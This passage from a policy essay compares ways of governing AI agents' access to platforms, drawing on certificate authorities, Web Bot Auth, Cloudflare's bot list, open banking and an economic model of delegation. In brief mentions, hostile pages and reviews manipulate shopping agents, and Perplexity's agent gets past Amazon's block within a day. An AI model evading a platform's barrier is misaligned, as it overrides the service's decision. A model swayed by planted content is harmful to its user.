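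Symantec, a far larger authority, admitted in 2015 that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the sites' owners, including Google. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reports that Google found several more using only public logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec then found another 164. In January 2017, according to Symantec, the independent researcher Andrew Ayer reported about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities.

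Google's investigation of Symantec began with 127 certificates and grew to at least 30,000 that Google considered improperly issued. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. CircleID (2017) reported that Symantec "strongly" objected to Google's response. Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015, and distrusting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web, so Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal of trust that ended in October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

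Entrust lost its place as a trusted authority in Chrome and Firefox without a known break-in. Ristić (2024) describes technical errors going back to 2020, followed by promises that Entrust broke. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November. Google applied its policy that an authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of trusting it. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) gave a similar reason for removing Entrust from Firefox, which was that Entrust's new commitments largely repeated those it had made in 2020. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called Google's decision disappointing and promised improvement.

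A small authority can therefore disappear within days, while a large one may survive for nearly two years after browser makers lose confidence in it. If one certifier vouched for a third of all AI agents, a regulator would also struggle to remove it quickly. Rejecting only an authority's new certificates, as browser makers did with Entrust, is less disruptive but would not be safe after a break-in like DigiNotar's.

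### The customer is the site being checked

Websites pay commercial certificate authorities, but the websites' visitors suffer most from a false certificate. A website gains little by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker can still get a false certificate for that site from a careless one. Careful checks cost an authority money but may not win it customers. Certifiers under the AI AGENT Act would have a similar conflict of interest if the agent providers they assessed paid them.

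The conflict is sharpest when an authority has to cancel certificates. Industry rules require it to do so within five days for many kinds of error, even harmless ones. In 2024 Entrust left thousands of faulty certificates in use beyond that limit because replacing them quickly would have disrupted its customers. Its reason was understandable, but an authority that makes exceptions whenever customers object isn't enforcing the rules.

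A certificate authority that charges no fees can still face pressure to leave faulty certificates in place. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates for free, found in 2020 that a software bug had affected about three million of them. It left more than a million in place past the deadline for revoking them, to avoid breaking the sites that used them. Its certificates lasted only 90 days, however, so the faulty ones soon expired.

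### Logs, shorter lifetimes and automation

Certificate Transparency, which Google's engineers developed after the DigiNotar attack, makes false certificates much easier to find. An authority submits each certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject certificates that lack these receipts. Each log links its entries cryptographically, so outsiders can detect an attempt to alter or delete one. Amazon can watch the logs for its own name and complain about any certificate it didn't request. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but using it in secret is hard.

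A shorter certificate lifetime limits how long a bad certificate can do harm. It also makes an authority easier to remove, because its customers have to replace their certificates soon anyway. Google gave both reasons when it proposed a nine-month limit for Symantec's certificates in 2017. The maximum lifetime was 398 days from 2020 and fell to 200 days in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029.

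Replacing certificates often is practical only if software does the work. Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015, using software to check that the applicant controls the address and to renew the certificate. It did much to make encrypted connections normal, even on small sites, and is now the largest authority. Automation works well here because control of an address is easy to test. An agent's loyalty and its resistance to prompt injection are harder for software to test, so a free, automatic certificate for agents would probably establish only who runs them.

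### Who enforces the rules

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary industry body. A proposal needs the support of two thirds of the authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers. In 2019 Google proposed a maximum certificate lifetime of about a year, and the authorities voted it down. Apple then announced that Safari would reject longer-lived certificates. The authorities complied because few customers would buy certificates that fail in Safari.

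The forum writes the rules, but Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla have most of the power to enforce them. Each runs a root programme to decide which authorities its software trusts. When Symantec said in 2015 that one of its root keys, which sit at the top of its system, would no longer follow the forum's rules, Google moved to distrust it. In *Proactive measures in digital certificate security* (2015), Google called the lack of compliance an "unacceptable risk" to users.

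The great advantage of these programmes is that a browser maker can act against an authority without the authority's consent. They work less well as a model of accountability. Mozilla debates its decisions in public, but Google complained in 2017 that Apple and Microsoft did not announce changes in trust beforehand. Mozilla's decisions also affect people who don't use Firefox, because much other software uses its list, as Ayer points out in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*.

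Google also has a conflict of interest. It announced its own certificate authority in January 2017, the month its investigation of Symantec began. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* documents Symantec's failures separately and describes the removal plan as a consensus among several browser makers, so the conflict doesn't make Google's case wrong. But an authority that only Google distrusted would lose access to most of the web's users and have no independent body to appeal to.

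### The dispute over Article 45

The EU tried to give governments more of this power when it revised eIDAS, its law on electronic identification. Under Article 45 of the 2024 version, browsers must recognise "qualified" website certificates and display the verified identity of the site's owner. National supervisors decide which authorities may issue them.

The EU has a reasonable argument. A shopper may want to know which company is behind a site, and a few browser makers, most of them American, can put a European certificate authority out of business. A supervisor works under public law, and courts can review its decisions.

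Browser makers and hundreds of security researchers objected that governments could force browsers to trust an authority that was unsafe or helped the state intercept traffic. The objection had some basis. In 2013, an authority operating under the French government's cybersecurity agency issued false certificates for Google's addresses, which a private network used to inspect its users' traffic. Google was able to restrict which addresses the agency could certify without first getting permission from a European supervisor.

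Lawmakers added an exception that lets a browser maker act on "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. The browser maker must notify the supervisor, who investigates. If the supervisor leaves the certificates' status unchanged, it asks the browser maker to end its measures. The DigiNotar breach would clearly have met this test. Entrust's case might not have, because Google was concerned about a long pattern of poor compliance rather than a breach. The exception therefore protects users better from a breach than from prolonged poor compliance.

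One way to reconcile the two sides is for a site to use an ordinary certificate to secure the connection and a qualified one only to display its owner's name. Browser makers would still decide what is safe for encryption, and governments would decide which legal identities to recognise. Similarly, a public body could verify which company is responsible for an AI agent, while security specialists test how the agent behaves.

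### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth is an attempt to let websites recognise agents and other automated visitors as reliably as browsers recognise websites. The current proposal comes from Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work at Cloudflare and Google. Suppose a start-up's agent visits the suitcase shop:

1. The start-up publishes its public key at a web address that it controls.
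2. The agent signs its request with the private key. The signature covers the shop's address and the times at which it was made and will expire. The request should also include a link to the published key.
3. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.

The start-up can publish a key without anyone's permission, and it can replace the key without losing its reputation because the shop recognises the start-up by its web address. The scheme still relies on certificate authorities. The shop trusts the key because an ordinary certificate authenticates the site that published it, so a false certificate could help an attacker substitute another key.

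The minimum signature also covers little of a request. If it covers only the shop's address, somebody who copies it from a product search can attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The signature doesn't cover the contents of an order unless the agent adds them. If a thief steals the private key, the start-up can remove the public key from its site but cannot make shops discard their saved copies. In the proposal's example, a shop may keep a copy for a day.

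| What the shop wants to know | Does a valid signature show it? |
|---|---|
| Did the request come from someone holding the start-up's key? | Yes |
| Is this the service that visited last week? | Yes, if it uses the same published address |
| Is the start-up honest, and is its agent safe? | No |
| Who is the user, and did she authorise this purchase? | No |
| Has a hostile product review misled the agent? | No |

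Meunier and Major acknowledge most of these limits. They leave delegation and the user's identity out of the protocol, and note that a dishonest provider can abandon one web address and start again at another. A signature makes it possible to hold an honest provider to account, but the shop needs other evidence to decide whether to trust it. Card networks' agent credentials are meant to supply some of that evidence for payments.

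The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved a working group on the subject in October 2025 and wanted finished specifications by April 2026. The group missed that date. According to Crawlbase, which sells web-scraping tools, it had not adopted the proposal by 18 August. Companies have gone ahead without the finished specifications, and PPC Land lists Vercel, Shopify and Visa among the early adopters.

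### Cloudflare as checker, gatekeeper and seller

The protocol lets any site keep its own list of acceptable agents, but a small shop lacks the time and knowledge to assess hundreds of them. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), from Cloudflare and Amazon, proposes a standard file in which a provider describes its agent's purpose, expected traffic and keys. This makes lists easier to compile, though the provider writes the description itself.

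Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, already runs the most important list. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for joining: an agent must identify itself reliably, by a Web Bot Auth signature or another approved method, and must not behave abusively. Cloudflare evaluates applications and removes services that break its rules, for instance by not fixing a vulnerability. The published rules describe no appeal. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* adds that applicants must generate enough traffic to qualify, and that Cloudflare delists agents that become inactive. These traffic rules would be a serious obstacle for someone running their own agent at home.

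A list like this is useful because Cloudflare sees traffic to millions of sites and can notice an agent attacking several at once. Its customers can still choose which kinds of AI visitor to block. But Cloudflare makes money both from protecting websites against bots and from serving agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* mentions its own remote browser for agents, Browser Rendering, alongside competing products from Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Agents that use those competitors may need Cloudflare's approval to reach its customers' sites.

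On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare added Web Bot Auth to its verification programme, began blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a trial in which sites could charge crawlers for access. Crawlbase, which has its own interest in keeping scraping cheap, thinks the timing was deliberate. Site owners may reasonably want payment, but a company that sets the default, checks identities and provides the means of charging has much to gain from strict defaults. There is no public evidence that Cloudflare has favoured its own products, though outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism.

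Cloudflare could partly remedy this by following the example of Certificate Transparency and publishing a log of every application, decision and removal, with reasons. Researchers could then compare how it treats its own customers and their competitors. If Cloudflare refused a small provider for a fault it had excused in a larger one, the small provider could cite the log.

Cloudflare distinguishes a bot that works for one company from an agent service that many people can direct. A shop may trust the service but not everyone who uses it, so Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the user. This could help a shop block one abusive customer without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. It could also let shops, and Cloudflare itself, track what individuals do through their agents.

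The IETF group has tried to avoid creating a new gatekeeper. The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not introduce any "choke points". The approved version, in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, commits the group to taking care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". It also excludes the rating of bots from the group's work, which leaves private companies to decide bots' reputations for themselves.

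*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a design closer to certificate authorities. Independent organisations called anchors would check agents against published policies and give them anonymous credentials. The suitcase shop would learn which anchor had approved an agent, but not which agent it was. It could limit how many requests each agent made, but it couldn't use the credential to exclude a competitor's agent without rejecting every agent that anchor had approved.

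This would make discrimination much harder, but sites could no longer audit an agent's behaviour or ban it by name. A dishonest provider might also collect several credentials if an anchor made registration easy, so a shop that accepted many anchors would be only as safe as the most careless of them. Rescorla and Barnes say the design is unfinished and has not yet had significant security analysis. They also note that a large company carrying traffic for many sites could run its own anchor. If Cloudflare did so, it might still decide which agents got a credential, but it could no longer recognise them when they used it.

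## What the cases share and where they differ

Cloudflare writes the rules for its list of approved bots, decides which bots join it, and removes bots that break them. British open banking divides these jobs among several bodies. The table shows who does each job in all eight cases.

| Case | Writes the rules | Admits participants | Runs the broker | Enforces | Hears appeals | Conflict of interest |
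|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Eight maintainers, four of them at Anthropic | Each server's operator and each directory's owner | Whoever runs a server | Each operator, on its own service | Maintainers for closed proposals, the directory's owner for listings | Maintainers' employers sell agents and hosting |
| Refusal of outside agents | The host platform | The host platform | The host platform | The host platform, by blocking or suing | The host platform, then the courts | The host sells advertising or has its own agent |
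| European order on Android | The Commission sets the duties, Google the certification terms | Google, or certifiers it approves | Google | The Commission against Google, Google against assistants | A body that Google appoints | Gemini competes with the assistants |
| AI AGENT Act (draft) | Congress and the FTC, with security standards from each platform | The FTC or a certifier, though a platform can still refuse | Each large platform | The FTC | The FTC | Platforms have rival agents, and providers can fund certifiers |
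| Open banking in Britain | The CMA and Open Banking Limited | The FCA | Each bank | The CMA and the FCA | The Financial Ombudsman Service, for customers | Banks pay for the body that writes the standard |
| App stores | Apple or Google | Apple or Google | Apple or Google | Apple or Google | The same company, then the courts | The company sells rival apps and takes a commission |
| Card networks | Visa or Mastercard | Issuers and acquirers, under network rules | The network | The network and the acquirers | The network, for disputed payments | The network attracts banks with fees that shops pay |
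| Certificate authorities | Authorities and browser makers together | Browser makers | The authorities | Browser makers | No independent body | Websites pay the authorities that check them, and Google owns one |

In every row, a business with a commercial interest runs or can run the broker, even where a regulator has stepped in. Britain left the banks in charge of their own interfaces, and the Commission left Google in charge of Android. The regulators took over writing some of the rules and, in Britain, deciding who is admitted. Brazil's central bank runs a broker itself, Pix, but it also regulates Pix's competitors.

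The cases differ in whether anyone can replace the operator. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of losing browser makers' trust, and websites bought their certificates elsewhere. Nobody can replace Google as the operator of Android's controls without replacing the software on the phone, so a regulator that distrusts Google has to keep watching it.

Handling appeals is the least developed of the jobs. A company rejected by Amazon, Apple or ChatGPT's directory has to complain to whoever rejected it or go to court.

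### A model of who can say no

*Delegation Rights*, by Yukun Zhang and Kemu Xu, models how the power to refuse affects investment. A user, an agent provider and a platform each spend money or effort before they bargain over the benefits. The user sets up her tasks, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform strengthens its systems. They cannot recover what they spent if the bargaining fails. The model also assumes that no contract can settle everything in advance, because agents and interfaces keep changing.

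The three investments multiply one another, so the agent creates no value if any party invests nothing. The agent also causes some harm to the platform and to third parties, which falls as the provider invests more. The parties then divide the net value by a standard formula, the Shapley value, which averages what each one adds over every order in which the three could join. The provider receives

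(2G + UA + AP − 2UP) / 6,

where G is the net value when all three cooperate, UA is what the user and the agent provider could achieve without the platform's cooperation, and AP and UP are the values for the other two pairs.

Under platform control, UA is zero because the platform can block the agent. Under user control, the law protects the user's choice to use an agent, so UA is positive and the provider gains a sixth of UA. A provider that expects a larger share invests more, but it still bears only part of the harm it causes, so it spends too little on prevention. Certified delegation combines the two rules. It protects an agent as user control does if the agent's expected harm is below a published limit, and it lets the platform refuse any other agent.

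Zhang and Xu chose the numbers in their simulations to illustrate the mechanism, and they stress that these do not estimate the effects of any real dispute. Total welfare fell 19.5% short of the best possible result under platform control, 17.5% short under user control and 9.5% short under certification. The provider invested less under platform control than under user control in all 14 variants they tried, and certification beat both alternatives in 13 of them.

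The simulations are less encouraging about certification than these figures suggest. Harm was only about 0.04 from the start, against output of more than 9, so almost all the gain came from the provider's larger investment. The model uses a single number for both an agent's usefulness and its safety, so a provider that spends money to pass a safety test automatically builds a more useful agent. In practice, spending on audits and logs may do little to improve an agent's performance on a task such as finding a suitcase.

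The standard also had to be set at about the right level, because certification beat both alternatives over only about 17% of the range of limits that Zhang and Xu tested. The best limit required more investment than the provider would have chosen for its own benefit, so Zhang and Xu suggest that certification might also need subsidies or lower access fees.

The assumption that a veto leaves the user and her agent with nothing is also too strong, because Perplexity's agent got past Amazon's barrier within a day. When a veto is only partly effective, platform control and user control differ less.

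### The same trade-off in round numbers

A simpler example, with invented numbers and not taken from Zhang and Xu, shows how the three rules can change a decision. A developer can spend 40 to build an agent that creates 100 of value. If the platform can veto the agent, the platform, the user and the developer split the 100 equally. If the user has a protected right to delegate, she and the developer split it between them. The agent causes 30 of harm to other people unless the developer pays for certification, which prevents all of it.

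| Rule | Developer's share | Developer's profit if it builds | Does it build? | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform veto | 33 | −7 | No | 0 |
| Protected right to delegate | 50 | 10 | Yes | 100 − 40 − 30 = 30 |
| Certification that costs 5 | 50 | 5 | Yes | 100 − 40 − 5 = 55 |
| Certification that costs 12 | 50 | −2 | No | 0 |

The developer won't build the agent if certification costs more than 10. Yet at a cost of 12, building the certified agent would still produce a net gain of 48, compared with 30 under an unconditional right. For any cost between 10 and 30, certification is worth having, but the developer won't pay for it alone, so the user, the platform or the public would have to pay part of the cost.

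A platform that helps write the certification standard could therefore regain its veto by raising the cost of certification from 5 to 11. It could also do so by leaving that cost at 5 and charging an access fee of 6. The developer could afford either charge alone, but the total of 11 would turn its profit into a loss. A regulator that approved the two charges separately might not notice their combined effect.

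The platform could also solve the problem itself by promising, before the developer spent anything, to admit the agent for five years at a fixed price. In the example, the platform makes no such promise, or makes one that nobody believes.

### Three principles for refusals

Even with certification, platforms will have to refuse some requests. Pattison and colleagues propose delegation, transparency and proportional restriction as principles for deciding when a platform may refuse.

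Delegation means that a user who may do something on a service should ordinarily be able to have an authenticated agent do it for her. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. Blocking the relative would block the patient's own authority. One objection is that platforms can stop people from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend might otherwise have paid for an account, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. This reply applies less well to the agent's provider, which may earn commissions or learn from the data the agent accesses. Pattison and colleagues would treat collecting training data while acting for the user as a breach of her authority.

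For transparency, platforms would disclose which agents they block and why, and agents would identify themselves and whoever authorised them. If the traveller could have read a page anonymously, her agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it. As with Perplexity and Amazon, agent providers have little reason to comply unless the law also limits when platforms can refuse agents.

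Proportional restriction requires evidence of a concrete risk, not speculation. The evidence can come from incidents, audits, or safety tests that reveal a credible way for an agent to cause harm. The principle still allows for places that exist for human company, such as support groups. In March 2026 an agent built on Claude began editing and creating Wikipedia articles, and the site's volunteers banned it. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the people who review new articles.

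### Agents that work only for their users

A right to delegate helps users less if the agent serves somebody else. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) contrasts agents that platform companies control for their own benefit with "agent advocates", which act only for their users. An advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. The paper compares it to a lawyer, who represents one side, rather than a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between two.

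Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be the default, because platforms already have the users and data and need to earn back their AI spending. An assistant that has learned a person's habits over several years could steer her far more precisely than an advertisement can, and she would find it hard to leave. To make advocates possible, they call for broad access to computing power and capable models that no platform owns, open standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting competitors out.

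Advocates would still need shared infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials for agents and "clearinghouses" that would check transactions between agents for fraud, collusion and prompt injection, and offer a remedy when something went wrong. They don't expect clearinghouses to become platforms, because each would do only one job. The card networks are a reason to doubt this. Visa mainly carries payments, yet the US Justice Department alleges that it used contracts to shut out rivals.

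An agent that is loyal to its user can still be manipulated. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which a platform and its sellers each maximise their own profit and, without communicating, end up exploiting the same weaknesses in shopping agents. Following the user's instructions more faithfully doesn't help, because the weakness lies in how the agent responds to pages designed to influence it. The paper suggests that regulators could require adversarial tests of an agent's resistance to this kind of influence.

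Marro and Torr (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that platforms have less power to refuse interoperability than they appear to. An agent can translate between two companies' data formats, which used to take weeks of engineering, and can use pages made for people when a company offers no interface for software. They conclude that interoperability is becoming cheap and "effectively unavoidable".

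The disputes so far support the claim about cost better than the claim about inevitability. Within days, ByteDance stopped its agent from operating WeChat, and Amazon's block on Muse left Meta's users with an error notice. A hobbyist can keep looking for ways around a block, but Amazon can readily sue a company that sells an agent to the public, and the company's customers will leave if the agent works only on some days. Marro and Torr also expect that websites may respond with harsher defences, such as feeding agents false data.

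### Server costs, advertising and other people's data

Platforms can reasonably object that agents use their servers, but their current bills are poor evidence of what agents working for users cost them. Pattison and colleagues cite figures showing that, on sites Cloudflare protects, crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting on a user's request. Marro and Torr accept that agents should obey rate limits and pay for what they use. Server costs therefore justify a cap or a fee more easily than a ban.

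Someone still has to set the fee for access. The European Commission has ordered Meta to let competing AI assistants back onto WhatsApp free of charge so they can answer users' messages. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, notes that the Commission had never before set a price of zero in an order under this part of EU competition law, and that it left open what fee would be lawful. For almost a year before October 2025, Meta had not charged for the assistants' replies to users' questions, which makes free access easier to defend there than at a service that has always charged.

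Lost advertising is a harder problem. Pattison and colleagues doubt that it justifies blocking agents, since the law lets people use ad blockers. But only some people install an ad blocker, while an assistant that comes with every phone could remove advertisements for nearly everyone. The effect also depends on the business. Amazon still makes a sale when an agent buys a suitcase, but a free news site may earn nothing when an agent summarises an article.

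Publishers have begun to sell AI companies access to their articles. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an agent could also decide whether an article is worth a few cents, a decision that takes most people more effort than the article is worth. Until these young markets work, a news site has a better reason than Amazon to refuse agents that don't pay.

For messaging, Zhang and Xu would certify agents task by task, so that permission to summarise a chat would not include permission to send a message. This would protect people from receiving mistaken messages, but it would not protect the friends whose words the agent reads. A standard could require the agent to process chats on the phone and keep no copy, which would reduce the intrusion without removing it.

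### The agent provider as the next gatekeeper

A few agent providers hold most of their own market, although the case for open access usually treats the agent provider as the challenger. In July 2026 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reported in *AI agents* that the leading developers together held more than 84% of the market for AI agents. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* names them as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The authority found that entering this market is easier than training a large model, but that newcomers struggle to grow because they have to reach users, obtain data and pay to run the models.

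*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a 2025 report for the think tank CERRE, identifies two dangers. The more immediate one is that established platforms keep out other companies' agents to protect their own. Agents could also become gatekeepers themselves and steer demand, which the report treats as a more distant danger. A year later, three companies hold most of the market, so this second danger no longer looks distant. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) warns of a monopoly or oligopoly that would concentrate "extraordinary power" in a few corporations.

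This complicates the right to delegate. Suppose most French travellers booked trains through ChatGPT. OpenAI could ask SNCF Connect for a commission on each ticket and rank it lower if it refused. SNCF Connect's best response would be to threaten to leave, but a law requiring it to admit ChatGPT would remove that threat. A law that requires services to admit agents therefore also needs to limit what the agents' providers can demand from those services. The AI AGENT Act's duty of loyalty might provide part of that limit by forbidding providers to steer users for their own benefit, but it protects the traveller and gives SNCF Connect no rights.

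Easier switching would help as well. Zhang and colleagues, who want agents to run on people's own devices, argue that users must be able to change providers without losing what the agent has learned about them. Warner's draft has no separate right of this kind. The Autorité de la concurrence encourages operators to promote portability and open standards, but a provider that profits from lock-in has little reason to act on encouragement alone. Portability also creates a security risk, because a file describing years of someone's habits would be valuable to a thief.

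Loyal agents don't remove the need for any of this. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a company could build an agent advocate, attract users with it and then turn it into a platform agent.

### The three models compared

| | Platform-owned | Regulator-specified | Open-standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Fast, with one company deciding | Slow, unless platforms may suspend first | Fast at each operator, but uneven across them |
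| Visibility of abuse | Detailed on one service, absent elsewhere | Broad if operators must report | Partial, unless operators share logs |
| Single points of failure | The platform's own systems and judgement | A shared registry or a dominant certifier | Few, but shared code can fail everywhere |
| Speed of change | Fastest | Slowest | Depends on agreement among rivals |
| Self-preferencing | Strongest temptation | Limited, but the operator keeps its motive | Moves to directories and defaults |
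| Capture | The rule-maker already serves the platform | Of the regulator or its certifiers | Of the committee that writes the standard |

A platform's speed is most useful in an emergency. Salesforce could cut off Klue at once, whereas a malicious server listed in several MCP directories would remain in each until that directory's owner removed it. A regulator can keep much of this speed by letting platforms suspend an agent first and justify the suspension afterwards. Zhang and Xu would put a time limit on emergency suspensions and require a logged technical reason. They would then give the provider notice, a chance to repair the fault and an appeal.

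How visible a system is depends more on what its operators must disclose than on who they are. Certificate Transparency made a system of competing certificate authorities easier to monitor than many single companies are. British banks report to one body, but fraud that moves from bank to bank can still look minor at each one.

Spreading the work among many operators limits the worst single loss but may raise the average yearly loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one broker serves 10 million people and has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. It would expose an average of 100,000 people a year. A hundred small brokers with 100,000 users each and weaker security, with a 3% yearly chance of a break-in at each, would expose an average of 300,000. If the failures were independent, there would be a 95% chance of at least one break-in each year, but each would reach only 100,000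 people. Small brokers are the better choice only if losing 10 million accounts at once would do much more than a hundred times the damage of losing 100,000, or if common security requirements bring their failure rate close to the large broker's.

Regulation has the most trouble keeping up with changes in AI. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that laws such as the Digital Markets Act could quickly become outdated because legislators wrote them without AI specifically in mind. The Android order adapted that law to assistants within six months, but Google has until August 2027 to deliver most of the features, and assistants may work quite differently by then. An order that specifies results instead of a technical method stays relevant longer, but compliance is harder to check. A platform can change its rules overnight, which helps it respond to an attack but can harm a start-up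 that has just built its product around the old rules.

No operating model removes self-preferencing or capture. Judge Donato could order Google to carry rival stores, but Google still designed the search box that failed to find them. An open standard prevents one company from owning the message format, but companies then compete for influence over the committee, the directory and the default setting. That influence is harder to abuse when decisions are public and rivals can object, as they can in the Model Context Protocol's process but not in OpenAI's or Anthropic's directory.

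### Jobs to separate and jobs to keep together

Different bodies can safely do different jobs when each can check the finished result it receives from another. A standards body can publish a message format, an assessor can sign a certificate, and a host platform can verify the signature without repeating the test. In Epic's case against Apple, the courts recognised that app review could be separated from distribution, but they ruled for Apple on this point and did not require it to review apps for other stores.

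Zhang and Xu consider three kinds of certifier. A platform knows its own systems best but can use safety requirements to raise its rivals' costs. A government agency has more authority and less reason to favour anyone, but it may lack current technical knowledge. They think independent auditors under public oversight are better at keeping the platform's interests out of technical judgements, especially where the platform has a competing agent. For low-risk connections, where the platform has little reason to exclude anyone, its own review may be enough. Their model doesn't determine who should certify, so these are their own judgements about institutions.

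The body that hears appeals must be separate from the one that issues refusals. This is easier to arrange than moving the broker, because the appeal body only has to examine disputed cases.

Some jobs go wrong when several organisations share them without a clear lead:

- **Current permissions and spending.** If a user allows one purchase, one party has to record that the agent has used the permission. Otherwise two shops can each accept a valid instruction.
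- **Cutting off access to an account.** The host platform should be able to stop a dangerous agent immediately, and the user should be able to cancel its permission in one place.
- **The first refund.** The user needs one company that must pay her before the others argue about fault, as her bank does in Britain after an unauthorised payment.

Zhang and Xu propose dividing responsibility according to who could best have prevented the loss. The provider would answer for an agent that exceeded its authority, the platform for discriminatory refusals and poor security, the user for knowingly authorising a malicious agent, and the certifier for a grossly negligent review. This is a sensible way to decide who ultimately bears the loss, but a traveller with the wrong suitcase can't be expected to investigate three companies before she gets her money back.

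### Conditions that favour each model

Platform ownership of the mediation layer works best where the platform has no agent of its own, users can easily switch to another platform, and a mistake would mainly hurt people who never agreed to the agent's involvement. A regional theatre, for example, can decide which agents may use its booking site. It has little to gain from excluding them, and a regulator would probably cost more than the abuse it prevented.

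Regulation is more useful where a few large companies control access, compete with the agents they admit and are hard to avoid. It also needs services similar enough for common rules to cover them, and participants that officials can identify and inspect. British banking met all these conditions. Phone operating systems meet most of them, though an assistant's resistance to manipulation is much harder to inspect than a bank's interface. Online shopping is too varied for detailed common rules on anything beyond identity, consent, revocation and appeals.

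An open standard suits a large and varied set of services when software can check the relevant facts, mistakes are easy to reverse, and users can replace an operator that performs badly. Proving control of a web address and searching a shop's catalogue both meet these conditions. The standard alone works poorly where a refused company needs a remedy, or where most of the traffic passes through one operator's servers.

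The conditions can differ within a single app. Tencent has a strong claim to control access to WeChat's private chats, provided someone outside the company can review its refusals. It has a much weaker claim to decide alone which agents may book a taxi in the app.
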